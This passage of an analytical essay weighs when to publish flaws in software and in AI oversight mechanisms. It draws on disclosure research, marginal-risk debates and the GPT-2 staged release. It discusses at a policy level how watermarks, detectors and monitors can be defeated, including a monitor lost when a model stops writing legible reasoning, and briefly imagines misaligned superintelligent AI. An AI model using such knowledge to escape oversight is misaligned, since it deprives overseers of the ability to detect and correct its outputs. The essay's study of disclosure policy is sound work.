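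This evidence supports delaying ready-to-run code more strongly than delaying a description. Having to write the exploit is the one obstacle that keeps unskilled attackers out, and published code removes it, while users can often protect themselves with a description alone. But the distinction depends on how hard it is to turn a description into an exploit, and AI agents have made that much easier.

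### Would someone else have found the flaw?

So far the comparison has been between publishing a flaw now and publishing it later. Rescorla asked whether researchers should report flaws at all. Suppose you are the first person to discover one. If you report it, the vendor releases a patch and an announcement, and attackers then exploit users who are slow to install the patch. If you keep quiet, there may be no attacks. But if a criminal finds the flaw, a small group will exploit it privately, and once somebody notices, the vendor will publish a patch and the public attacks will follow as well. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

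p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the probability that a criminal finds the flaw. If p is one half, the private attacks would have to do more damage than the public ones to justify reporting it. If p is one tenth, they would have to do more than nine times as much.

Rescorla could not observe p directly, so he looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. He assumed that a program has a fixed number of flaws and that people find them in random order. If researchers have found a large share of them, new discoveries should become rarer. If discoveries continue at the same pace, the supply must be so large that two people would rarely find the same flaw.

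He took his data from a public database, limited to widely used programs with at least 20 recorded flaws. He found no significant decline in the rate of discovery in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He then pooled all the flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate the decline. Even on that estimate, finding half of the flaws would have taken nearly three years, and the chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within a year is about 22 percent.

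Rescorla was still not convinced that reporting was worthwhile. People generally prefer harm later to harm now, and economists express this as a discount rate. To justify reporting a flaw, its discovery by a criminal would have to be 12 percent more damaging than disclosure at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and about 50 percent more damaging at a rate of 12 percent. He thought both unlikely, because secret attacks tend to leak within about a month, while users take much longer to install patches.

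He recommended shifting some effort from finding flaws to helping users recover and install patches, but he did not claim to have shown that finding flaws is useless. He also limited his argument to routine flaws of familiar types. Research that reveals a new type of flaw might still be worth publishing, and some of the findings about AI oversight are closer to this exception. Users learn more from a study showing that a whole family of watermarks fails under translation than from a report of one more browser bug.

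The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that flaws are found in random order. Rescorla acknowledged that people sometimes rediscover flaws, probably because some are much more obvious than others. Researchers also learn from each other's work and look in the same places. Two people could therefore often find the same flaw while thousands of obscure ones remain, and the overall rate of discovery would hardly change. So a steady rate doesn't show that rediscovery is rare.

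### What OpenBSD's old code showed

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system, to test whether the supply of undiscovered flaws runs down. OpenBSD's source code is public, so they could see when each flaw had entered it. They counted 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. Of these, 62 percent had been there since before the first version they studied, and 61 percent of the latest version's code was equally old, so the old code had produced flaws roughly in proportion to its size. But people reported flaws less often over time, and the statistical evidence for this decline was strong.

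In a note added to his earlier paper on rediscovery, Andy Ozment wrote that the supply of flaws had started to run down later, and more slowly, than he had predicted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, although the developers did not necessarily write safer code.

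Rescorla had said that better data might reveal effects his could not. His database often recorded the affected versions wrongly or not at all, and his statistical tests had little power when he examined programs separately. These problems probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. However, OpenBSD is a single system known for its security, and neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lose interest in an old program, reports will decline even if the flaws are still there.

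### Why the estimates of rediscovery differ

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted rediscoveries directly. Microsoft's security bulletins showed that more than one party had independently discovered 14 flaws, or 7.7 percent of the total. The sample was small, but it was enough to show that rediscovery was not negligible.

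Two larger estimates followed in 2017 and seemed to contradict each other. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. In a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint, it put the chance that somebody else finds such a flaw at about 5.7 percent a year, and the average time from private discovery to public disclosure at 6.9 years. *Taking Stock* (2017), a Belfer Center paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year. The answer mattered to governments because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves its country's citizens exposed if others are likely to find it.

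RAND studied flaws that had stayed secret long enough to be in somebody's private collection, which leaves out many that are easy to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws reported to software makers, including many that were easier to find. Neither figure is therefore an average for all flaws. Other people will probably find an obvious flaw sooner than one that took a researcher months to find in an obscure component.

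Both methods also miss some rediscoveries, because criminals do not report the flaws they find and a vendor may not record a second report of the same flaw. Sophos' Naked Security blog pointed out that one such estimate missed criminals' unreported finds, and warned that the true rediscovery rate could be much higher.

If the risk of rediscovery stayed at 5.7 percent a year, the low figure, somebody else would still find about a third of RAND's flaws within 6.9 years. Under Rescorla's formula and his assumption that every rediscoverer is a criminal, reporting would then be worthwhile if private attacks did more than twice as much damage as public ones. Over a 90-day embargo, the same rate gives a risk of only about 1.4 percent. A low rate of rediscovery is therefore a much better argument for a three-month delay than for long-term secrecy.

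### Do the old figures still hold?

AI has changed the conditions behind most of these figures. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) quotes Project Zero's view that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year.

The clearest change is in speed. The honeypot study's average was 16 days, while the OCaml patch in August 2026 drew a probe in about ten minutes. That was a single case, and a probe is not a successful attack. But Schneier noted that Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough idea of the problem, so a description may now give attackers much of what they could previously get only from code.

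The rediscovery figures are probably out of date too. They describe people with different skills who searched by hand. If different models now tend to find the same flaws, as Anthropic reports, Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found in random order is even less realistic. So many flaws now arrive that the busy periods in Mitra and Ransbotham's data may have become normal. If attackers still take advantage of overworked defenders, full disclosure would speed up attacks more today than it did in 2006.

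These changes have opposite effects in Rescorla's formula. A greater risk that criminals find a flaw on their own strengthens the case for reporting it, but faster attacks on published flaws weaken that case unless users receive the patch just as quickly. Rescorla recommended automatic updates because they reduce the damage that follows publication. Updates don't help if nobody will fix the flaw. People who rely on an abandoned deepfake detector can benefit from learning about its weakness only if they stop trusting its results.

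## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Someone can usually fix a flaw in software, but not in an abandoned detector. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes this difference central to a general account of when publishing research reduces misuse and when it increases misuse. AI researchers who favoured open publication had been borrowing arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments held for AI.

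### What attackers gain

An attacker gains from a publication only if they learn something new from it and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that the attacker would have obtained anyway, through their own research or from other attackers. The more easily attackers discover and share a method, the less they gain from its publication.

Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", because researchers who all expect each other to publish will hold nothing back. This is the most debatable part of their account, since a developer who expects a competitor to release a similar tool next month cannot decide for the competitor, and holding back may only deprive honest users of the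 tool for a month. But the competitor may be planning to publish because it expects the same of the developer.

Whether attackers can use a publication depends on whether they read and understand research, how much else they need for an attack, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into one. People of middling ability gain the most, because the least able cannot apply the finding and the most able could have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing working code extends it to people with little skill, and publishing an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it to highly skilled people. AI agents probably lower both limits of the range, since they help unskilled people apply a paper and help fairly skilled people do without it.

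### What defenders gain

Defenders don't gain from a warning about an obvious misuse they already know about, but a warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse are often large technology companies, whose own researchers could have made the same discovery. That is true of Google and its watermark, but not of a school or newspaper that relies on someone else's detector.

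The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will look for a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to put in place. Some weaknesses are superficial, while others are part of a system's basic design. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but if a door lock is flawed, each landlord has to decide to replace it.

### Why software is a favourable case

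Software does well on most of these points. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find flaws themselves, because new flaws keep appearing and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore accept that publishing software flaws is often good for security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

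Other fields lack some of these advantages. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make a new one may not help anyone prepare for it. Instructions for enriching uranium would have helped India and Pakistan build bombs in the 1960s, but not shelters. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and he acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, as they had accused Hobbs a century and a half earlier.

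Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to fix because AI imitates people and so exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can replace that habit. A program might detect synthetic voices, but using it widely could require surveillance of private calls and a lot of computing, and it could flag real people by mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

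They reach this conclusion by comparing examples rather than counting cases, and they call their analysis preliminary. Publishing software flaws also favours defenders less than it did in 2020, because attackers now derive exploits from patches much faster and many reported flaws still await a fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe also limit their account to security. They say that a decision to publish should consider other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, but they don't weigh them. When a tool only happens to defeat a watermark, detector or monitor, those other benefits are the reason it exists.

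### Watermarks, detectors and monitors compared

The table applies the same factors to a software bug and to three kinds of oversight mechanism. "Attackers" here means anyone who wants to escape oversight.

| | Software bug | Watermark | Detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would attackers know anyway? | Often the flaw itself, since many people search for flaws | That rewriting weakens text watermarks, but less often how far a given tool does so | A lot if the detector is open to everyone | Little about a company's private monitor, more about published designs |
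| What would defenders know anyway? | Perhaps nothing until someone reports the flaw | The holder of the key can run tests, but most outsiders cannot | An active maker can run tests, but the people who rely on the results seldom do | The operator sees the alarms but not what the monitor missed |
| Who can use the knowledge? | Programmers and AI agents with a description, anyone with working code | Anyone with a finished tool | Anyone with a finished tool | People who build or misuse AI agents, and possibly the agents |
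| Does a fix exist? | Usually a complete one | A stronger mark for new content, none for old | Retraining, until another new tool appears | Sometimes, but not if the model no longer writes down its reasoning |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Quickly through automatic updates, slowly on neglected devices | At once in hosted models, only by choice in open-weight ones | At once in a hosted service, never in an abandoned program | As fast as each operator changes its own system |

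Whether publishing a tool that defeats watermarks helps defenders more than attackers depends a lot on who runs the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a company can mark everything its hosted model produces. But someone running an open-weight model can leave the mark out. The model's developer can issue a better watermark but can't make people use it.

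A watermark can be useful even if people can remove it. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe watermarks as a source of friction. Someone may easily remove the mark from one text, but even a skilled attacker would find it complicated to remove marks from a large share of the texts on a platform. A platform could therefore still use weak watermarks to estimate how much of its content comes from AI. This argument is less reassuring about tools that defeat watermarks incidentally, because it is about deliberate attackers. A translation program built into a popular browser could weaken watermarks in millions of texts without anyone trying to.

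Unlike most software patches, detectors tend to become less effective as more people gain access to them. Susser and colleagues use an existing term for this, the "detection dilemma". An improved detector may therefore start to lose its advantage as soon as its maker opens it to everyone, but a restricted one helps fewer of the people who need it.

A monitor may be defeated without an attacker. For example, a business might switch to a model that reasons in internal numbers because it is cheaper, and lose the ability to read the model's reasoning. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that researchers could treat such unintended harm in much the same way as attacks, with careless users in place of attackers. One difference is that the remedy may be a change to the technology itself, which its makers can sometimes make before they publish.

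### An invented example with a repair

Made-up numbers can show how these factors work together. Suppose a new translation program happens to defeat a watermark. Attackers who have the method do 10 units of harm a month until the watermark is repaired. Honest use of the program is worth 4 units a month. Publication brings outside help and more pressure, so the watermark's owner needs 2 months to repair it after publication, but 3 months after a private warning. If the program's maker waits to publish, attackers rediscover the method privately after T months, where T is at most 3.

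If the maker publishes at once, attackers have two months before the repair, and honest users lose nothing. If the maker waits for the repair, honest users lose three months of use, worth 12 units, and attackers do harm from month T until month 3.

Cost of publishing at once = 2 × 10 = 20

Cost of waiting = 10(3 − T) + 12 = 42 − 10T

Publishing does less harm than waiting if attackers would rediscover the method in less than 2.2 months. If they would take one month, waiting causes 32 units of harm, compared with 20 for publishing. If they would take the full three months, waiting causes only 12.

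The threshold of 2.2 is the sum of one month from faster repair after publication and 1.2 months from the honest use that waiting would prevent. For an exploit with no honest use, the threshold would be only one month, so the case for immediate release is stronger for a useful tool than for an exploit that does the same damage. The one-month difference in repair time is close to the 29 days that Arora and colleagues estimated for software patches, but watermark owners may respond differently.

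The maker won't know T in advance but can use its average, counting anything over three months as three, because the harm from waiting falls linearly as T rises. If attackers either have the method already or will not find it within three months, a 27 percent chance that they have it is enough to favour publishing. If the risk of rediscovery is instead the same every month, publishing is better only when the chance of rediscovery within three months exceeds about 48 percent. RAND's estimate for software flaws implied a chance of only 1.4 percent over a similar period, and at that rate waiting would clearly have been better.

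The example is probably too favourable to publishing in one respect, because it assumes that a few attackers with a secret method do as much harm as everyone who could use a public one. If secret attacks did 5 units of harm a month instead of 10, waiting would result in 27 − 5T units of harm, and the threshold would fall from 2.2 months to 1.4.

### The same example without a repair

Now suppose that nobody can repair the watermark, perhaps because the marked files are already in circulation. Suppose also that whoever rediscovers the method publishes it. After T months everyone has the method, whatever the maker decided, so releasing the tool now makes a difference only during those T months:

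Change in welfare from releasing now = (4 − 10)T + L

Leaving aside L, the value of learning sooner that the watermark fails, release now loses 18 units if T is three months and 72 units if T is a year. In the earlier example, quick rediscovery was a reason to publish because publication also brought the repair forward. Without a repair, quick rediscovery only makes the loss smaller, so it may excuse a release but is not evidence that the release did any good.

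The case for release therefore depends on L being worth more than 6 units for each month gained. It could be if people respond to the warning by changing their behaviour, which can partly substitute for a repair. Suppose they stop relying on the watermark two months after any release, and monthly harm then falls from 10 units to 3 because a missing watermark no longer makes a forgery look genuine. Those two months of higher harm occur whether release comes now or later. In the long run, releasing T months earlier adds 3T of harm and 4T of honest use, so it is slightly better.

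The maker can often issue that warning without releasing the tool. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all available forms of disclosure, from basic results to easy-to-use tools. A short notice that a watermark does not survive translation would provide much of L and help attackers less than the tool would, but honest users would still have to wait for the tool.

The result also depends on the assumption that whoever rediscovers the method publishes it. Suppose attackers find the method after three months and keep it secret. If the maker withholds the tool for a year, attackers do 90 units of harm and honest users get nothing. If the maker releases it immediately, attackers do 120 units of harm but honest users gain 48, for a net loss of 72. Release is better by 18 units, even before counting what the public learns.

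Shevlane and Dafoe would also object to defining T as the time until another researcher publishes. Under their rule, the maker should imagine that other researchers would hold back too. T would then be the time until attackers found the method and spread it themselves. That might be much longer, and each additional month adds 6 units to the harm from releasing now.

### What the numbers leave out

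A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Four units of honest use might be a small convenience for a million people, while ten units of harm might fall on a few people whose lives a forgery ruins. If we add these up, we assume the convenience can make up for the damage, although the people who benefit will probably never compensate the victims.

The example also assumes that the watermark worked perfectly and there was no harm until the tool appeared. In practice, watermarks may already create the false confidence that Ziv described, and Susser and colleagues add that policymakers may treat them as a quick fix and put off harder decisions. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises using AI labels to judge whether content is accurate or deceptive, which is a separate question from whether AI made it. If people are making these mistakes, they benefit somewhat from learning that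 the mechanism is weak, even if no attacker exploits the weakness. Similarly, if a detector rejects a photographer's genuine picture because of its file format, the photographer benefits when the people who rely on the detector learn of the problem.

The value of knowing a mechanism's limits depends on whether anyone would have found them otherwise. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Watermarking* that every tool for tracking AI content has important technical limits, and that independent assessment can be critical to making sure people adopt tools that work. If nobody has independently assessed a mechanism, a tool that defeats it by accident may be the first public evidence of the mechanism's limits.

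### Does it matter if similar tools already exist?

Attackers may already have another tool that works almost as well as the one being released, but the analysis so far has counted all the harm that follows a release against it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that judgements about open-weight models should focus on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older technology such as web search.

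Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that the incomplete studies could not by themselves show an increased risk from open models, but did not say that the studies were wrong.

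In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been faking such images with Photoshop for years, but someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it without any skill. Many image models could run on a phone, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible.

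Such estimates can go out of date quickly. The February 2024 estimate about software flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The shorter disclosure deadlines of November 2026 suggest this assumption may no longer hold. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described it as unclear how much additional risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

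Counting only the marginal risk can reverse the result of the example without a repair. If existing translation programs already cause 8 of the 10 units of harm, the new one adds only 2, and releasing it now changes welfare by (4 − 2)T, a gain. But the maker must measure the benefit in the same way. If the existing programs translate nearly as well, the new one may add much less than 4 units of honest use. A maker who subtracts what already exists from the harm but not from the benefit will nearly always conclude in favour of release.

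Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this kind of reasoning four years before Kapoor and colleagues published. They thought researchers should ignore both the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature and the likelihood that someone else will publish. The disagreement comes partly from the difference between making a single choice and setting a policy. A developer with one tool to release can reasonably ask what that tool will change, but a conference or code host that sets rules for thousands of releases has to consider what happens if every developer concludes that their own tool changes little.

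Kapoor and colleagues note that marginal risk is not a complete test for release, because their method does not weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. The idea still spread quickly. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. Later that year, researchers preparing OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models compared them with models already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little once the weights were public.

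### Can many small releases add up?

Suppose a detector still recognises 95 percent of watermarked texts after people run them through the most damaging program available. Ten companies then release new translation programs one after another, and each program lowers the figure by five points. Each company can truthfully say its program made little difference, but by the end the detector recognises only 45 percent.

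The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes this objection, warning that small increases in risk can compound even if each release seems acceptable. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that developers can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies that each add 1 percent a month together add 10 percent.

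Accumulated harm alone doesn't prove that the releases were a mistake. If each company correctly measured the harm its program added to the previous situation, and the program added more benefit than harm, then the ten releases together also did more good than harm. The objection is much stronger against a rule that approves any release with a "small" added risk, regardless of its benefit. It is also stronger if companies underestimate the harm, which is easy when each step is hard to measure.

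Developers can also underestimate their combined risk when each assumes that the others will go ahead regardless. A commenter on the blog post imagined three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent AI, and a 90 percent chance that the first one built would be fatally misaligned. The total risk of disaster is 89.28 percent. With only two developers it would be 86.4 percent, so the third adds 2.88 points. If each developer calculates its own contribution this way, the three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. Makers of tools that defeat the same watermark could make the same mistake if each assumed that the others would release theirs anyway.

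In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline because the least careful company could then set the standard for all the others. At least six AI companies' safety policies allowed or implied such a baseline in October 2025. The researchers compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mining company could say that its own precautions would not have saved him, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

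Williams and colleagues also list conditions under which another risky model would not change the risk of misuse. Attackers would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions may fail for oversight mechanisms as well. Few people may know that an obscure image editor defeats a watermark, and fewer still will install it. If a popular phone maker adds the same function to its camera, far more people will have it, even though the method is no more powerful.

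One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The second baseline changes as riskier models are released, so each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use. In the translation example, a fixed baseline would show the whole fall from 95 to 45 percent. But it would not show which program to block, since the tenth is no worse than the first nine, and blocking it would leave those nine in use.

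Tse and colleagues accept using marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, but they advise developers to review periodically whether accumulated risk has changed what is acceptable to release. The many unconnected makers of translation programs and image formats can't easily do such a review. A watermark's owner can do it more easily because it has the detector and can measure how much of the watermark survives each new tool.

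## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published four versions of its text generator GPT-2, from the smallest to the largest, and studied the effects as it went. As the versions improved, their text also became a little harder to detect, although OpenAI had not built GPT-2 to defeat detectors.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for several paragraphs, though good results often took a few tries. OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with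 1.5 billion. It conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it expected few to do so at first and wanted the field to use the time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI had no public schedule at this point and promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. It began to call the plan a "staged release" in May, when it released a version with 355 million parameters. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had revised its position on withholding the model. Before the release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of the model, how soon others might replicate it, and whether anyone was already misusing it. It also published roughly 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, including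 unreleased versions, so that outsiders could work on detection.

The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed in August. By then four research institutions were studying the full model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell tested whether people believed its text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas examined whether detectors still worked after someone had adapted the model. OpenAI said that their findings, or misuse of the August version, could still change its plan to release the full model. It released the full model in November.

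Many researchers disliked the original decision. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), the former head of OpenAI's policy team, recalls that people called it marketing, a breach of academic norms, or the work of naive young people. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably without considering misuse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because few people had argued that side carefully, but did not claim to know the right answer. The suspicion of marketing was hard to dispel because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, as Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews.

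### Was the text believable, and could detectors recognise it?

In one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of a group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the samples, as a disinformation team might, so the result applies to GPT-2 with human selection. In August, OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious.

In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of ten for three of the versions: 6.07 for 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. It took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. This is an argument from marginal risk, but the 774-million-parameter version, released in August, had already raised the score by 0.65, more than three times as much as the last step.

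OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing ones reached the low to mid-90s. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is wrong 5 percent of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts.

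By November OpenAI had a detector that recognised about 95 percent of text from the largest version, a rate it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The Middlebury researchers had shown they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

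OpenAI also cited detection as one reason for publishing the largest model. Its researchers had found that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger versions. Outsiders with only the smaller versions might build detectors that failed against anyone who had rebuilt the full model. Outsiders already had sample texts from the full model, but the weights let them generate new text under other conditions, which mattered because detection accuracy depended heavily on how the text was produced. OpenAI released its detector as well, and acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade it.

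### Does a good detector need a public generator?

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made a stronger case for release in May 2019. They built Grover, a model similar in design to GPT-2 that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and website. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that readers trusted propaganda more after Grover had rewritten it. The researchers also adapted Grover to detect its own articles, and it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors. They concluded that keeping generators private would leave defenders with little recourse, while a propagandist could gather the data and train such a model for about $35,000.

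In the test, each detector trained on 5,000 human and 5,000 Grover articles, then classified 8,000 new articles. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage each detector classified correctly, by the size of the Grover model that generated the fake articles.

| Detector and its size | Fakes by 1.5-billion model | Fakes by 355-million model | Fakes by 124-million model |
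|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover, 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT (a Google model), 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |

The headline comparison exaggerates how much a detector gains from being related to the generator, because the winning detector was also more than four times the size of its rivals. At equal size, Grover's lead over GPT-2 on the hardest fakes was about 9 points. Making the Grover detector larger added another 12. (The best rival in these detailed results scored 70 percent, slightly below the 73 in the paper's summary.)

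The detectors also needed examples to train on. With only a few articles from the largest Grover, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, but it rose to about 78 percent when Zellers and colleagues added thousands of articles by a smaller version. This gives staged release some support, since text from a smaller public model can help train a detector for the larger one. A Grover detector also recognised news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96 percent accuracy. One public generator may therefore help detect text from several others, in which case not every developer has to publish its own.

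OpenAI's November detector is further evidence against the strong form of the argument. It was built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with at most 355 million parameters, and still reached about 95 percent on text from a much larger model of a different design. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI had trained its detector on plenty of GPT-2's output, which a developer can supply without releasing weights, either as a collection of samples or through a hosted service.

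Later work showed that such detectors did not work on every type of text. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites a study by Adelani and colleagues in which GPT-2 generated fake product reviews that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could detect accurately.

The Grover team at first only partly followed its own argument. It published the training code and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that he thought the detectors were a sufficient defence, but that immediate release might have annoyed colleagues who considered such models dangerous. The team published the largest generator in September, when similar models were already available.

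### What did it cost to rebuild GPT-2?

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. His account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, puts the work at about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google gave him free computing time, which he told Shevlane was worth about $43,000.

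OpenAI staff explained their fears to Leahy without fully persuading him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher argued for holding back anyway, because developers of more dangerous systems would one day need time for safety work and should be able to take it without others rushing ahead. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. The model also turned out to be weaker than GPT-2.

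On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third version, two master's students at Brown University published a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. They had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the Grover team's published code and repeated that team's argument that large generators were the best means of detecting generated text. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Google again provided the computing. According to Shevlane, the students used about $500,000 worth across ten attempts, and the first attempt was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

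In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output users could steer more easily. By the time OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, comparable models had been public for more than ten weeks. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" that kept such a model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

Even that delay needed help from competitors. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 limited their own releases to match OpenAI's, although AI21 thought the danger was overstated. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger model and published the code but not the weights. But a team in Google's cloud business gave computing time to the people who rebuilt GPT-2, apparently because their work advertised Google's chips. Shevlane and Dafoe advise choosing the rule you would want the whole field to follow, which is hard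 to do when some companies profit from breaking it.

Falling prices limit any such delay. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model of GPT-2's ability cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, a fall of roughly 2.5 times a year. If a model costs C dollars to train today and someone can spend B dollars, price alone keeps them out for about

ln(C/B) / ln(2.5) years

By that estimate, a person with $5,000 would have to wait two and a half years to replicate a model that costs $50,000. The students at Brown needed only six months because Google paid. A maker who estimates the delay from the price of replication should therefore also consider who might sponsor a replication.

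Clark suspects that OpenAI itself shortened the delay, because withholding the model made people want to prove the company wrong. This fits Leahy, who told Shevlane that rebuilding something scary was "much cooler". But other companies held back because of OpenAI's warning, so the overall effect on replication is uncertain.

### Did staging prevent misuse?

OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse doesn't show that staged release worked, because there was no similar model released all at once in February 2019 to compare it with. The closest comparison is the period after 22 August, when anyone could download an equivalent of the full model. If the delay had been preventing a lot of misuse, some of it should have appeared then. OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November, although ten weeks is a short time to look.

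OpenAI also had few ways to detect misuse. People ran the released versions on their own computers, where the company could not see what they did, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its detector was too inaccurate to search the internet for GPT-2's text without producing a very large number of false alarms, so a spammer who did not disclose using the model might well have gone unnoticed.

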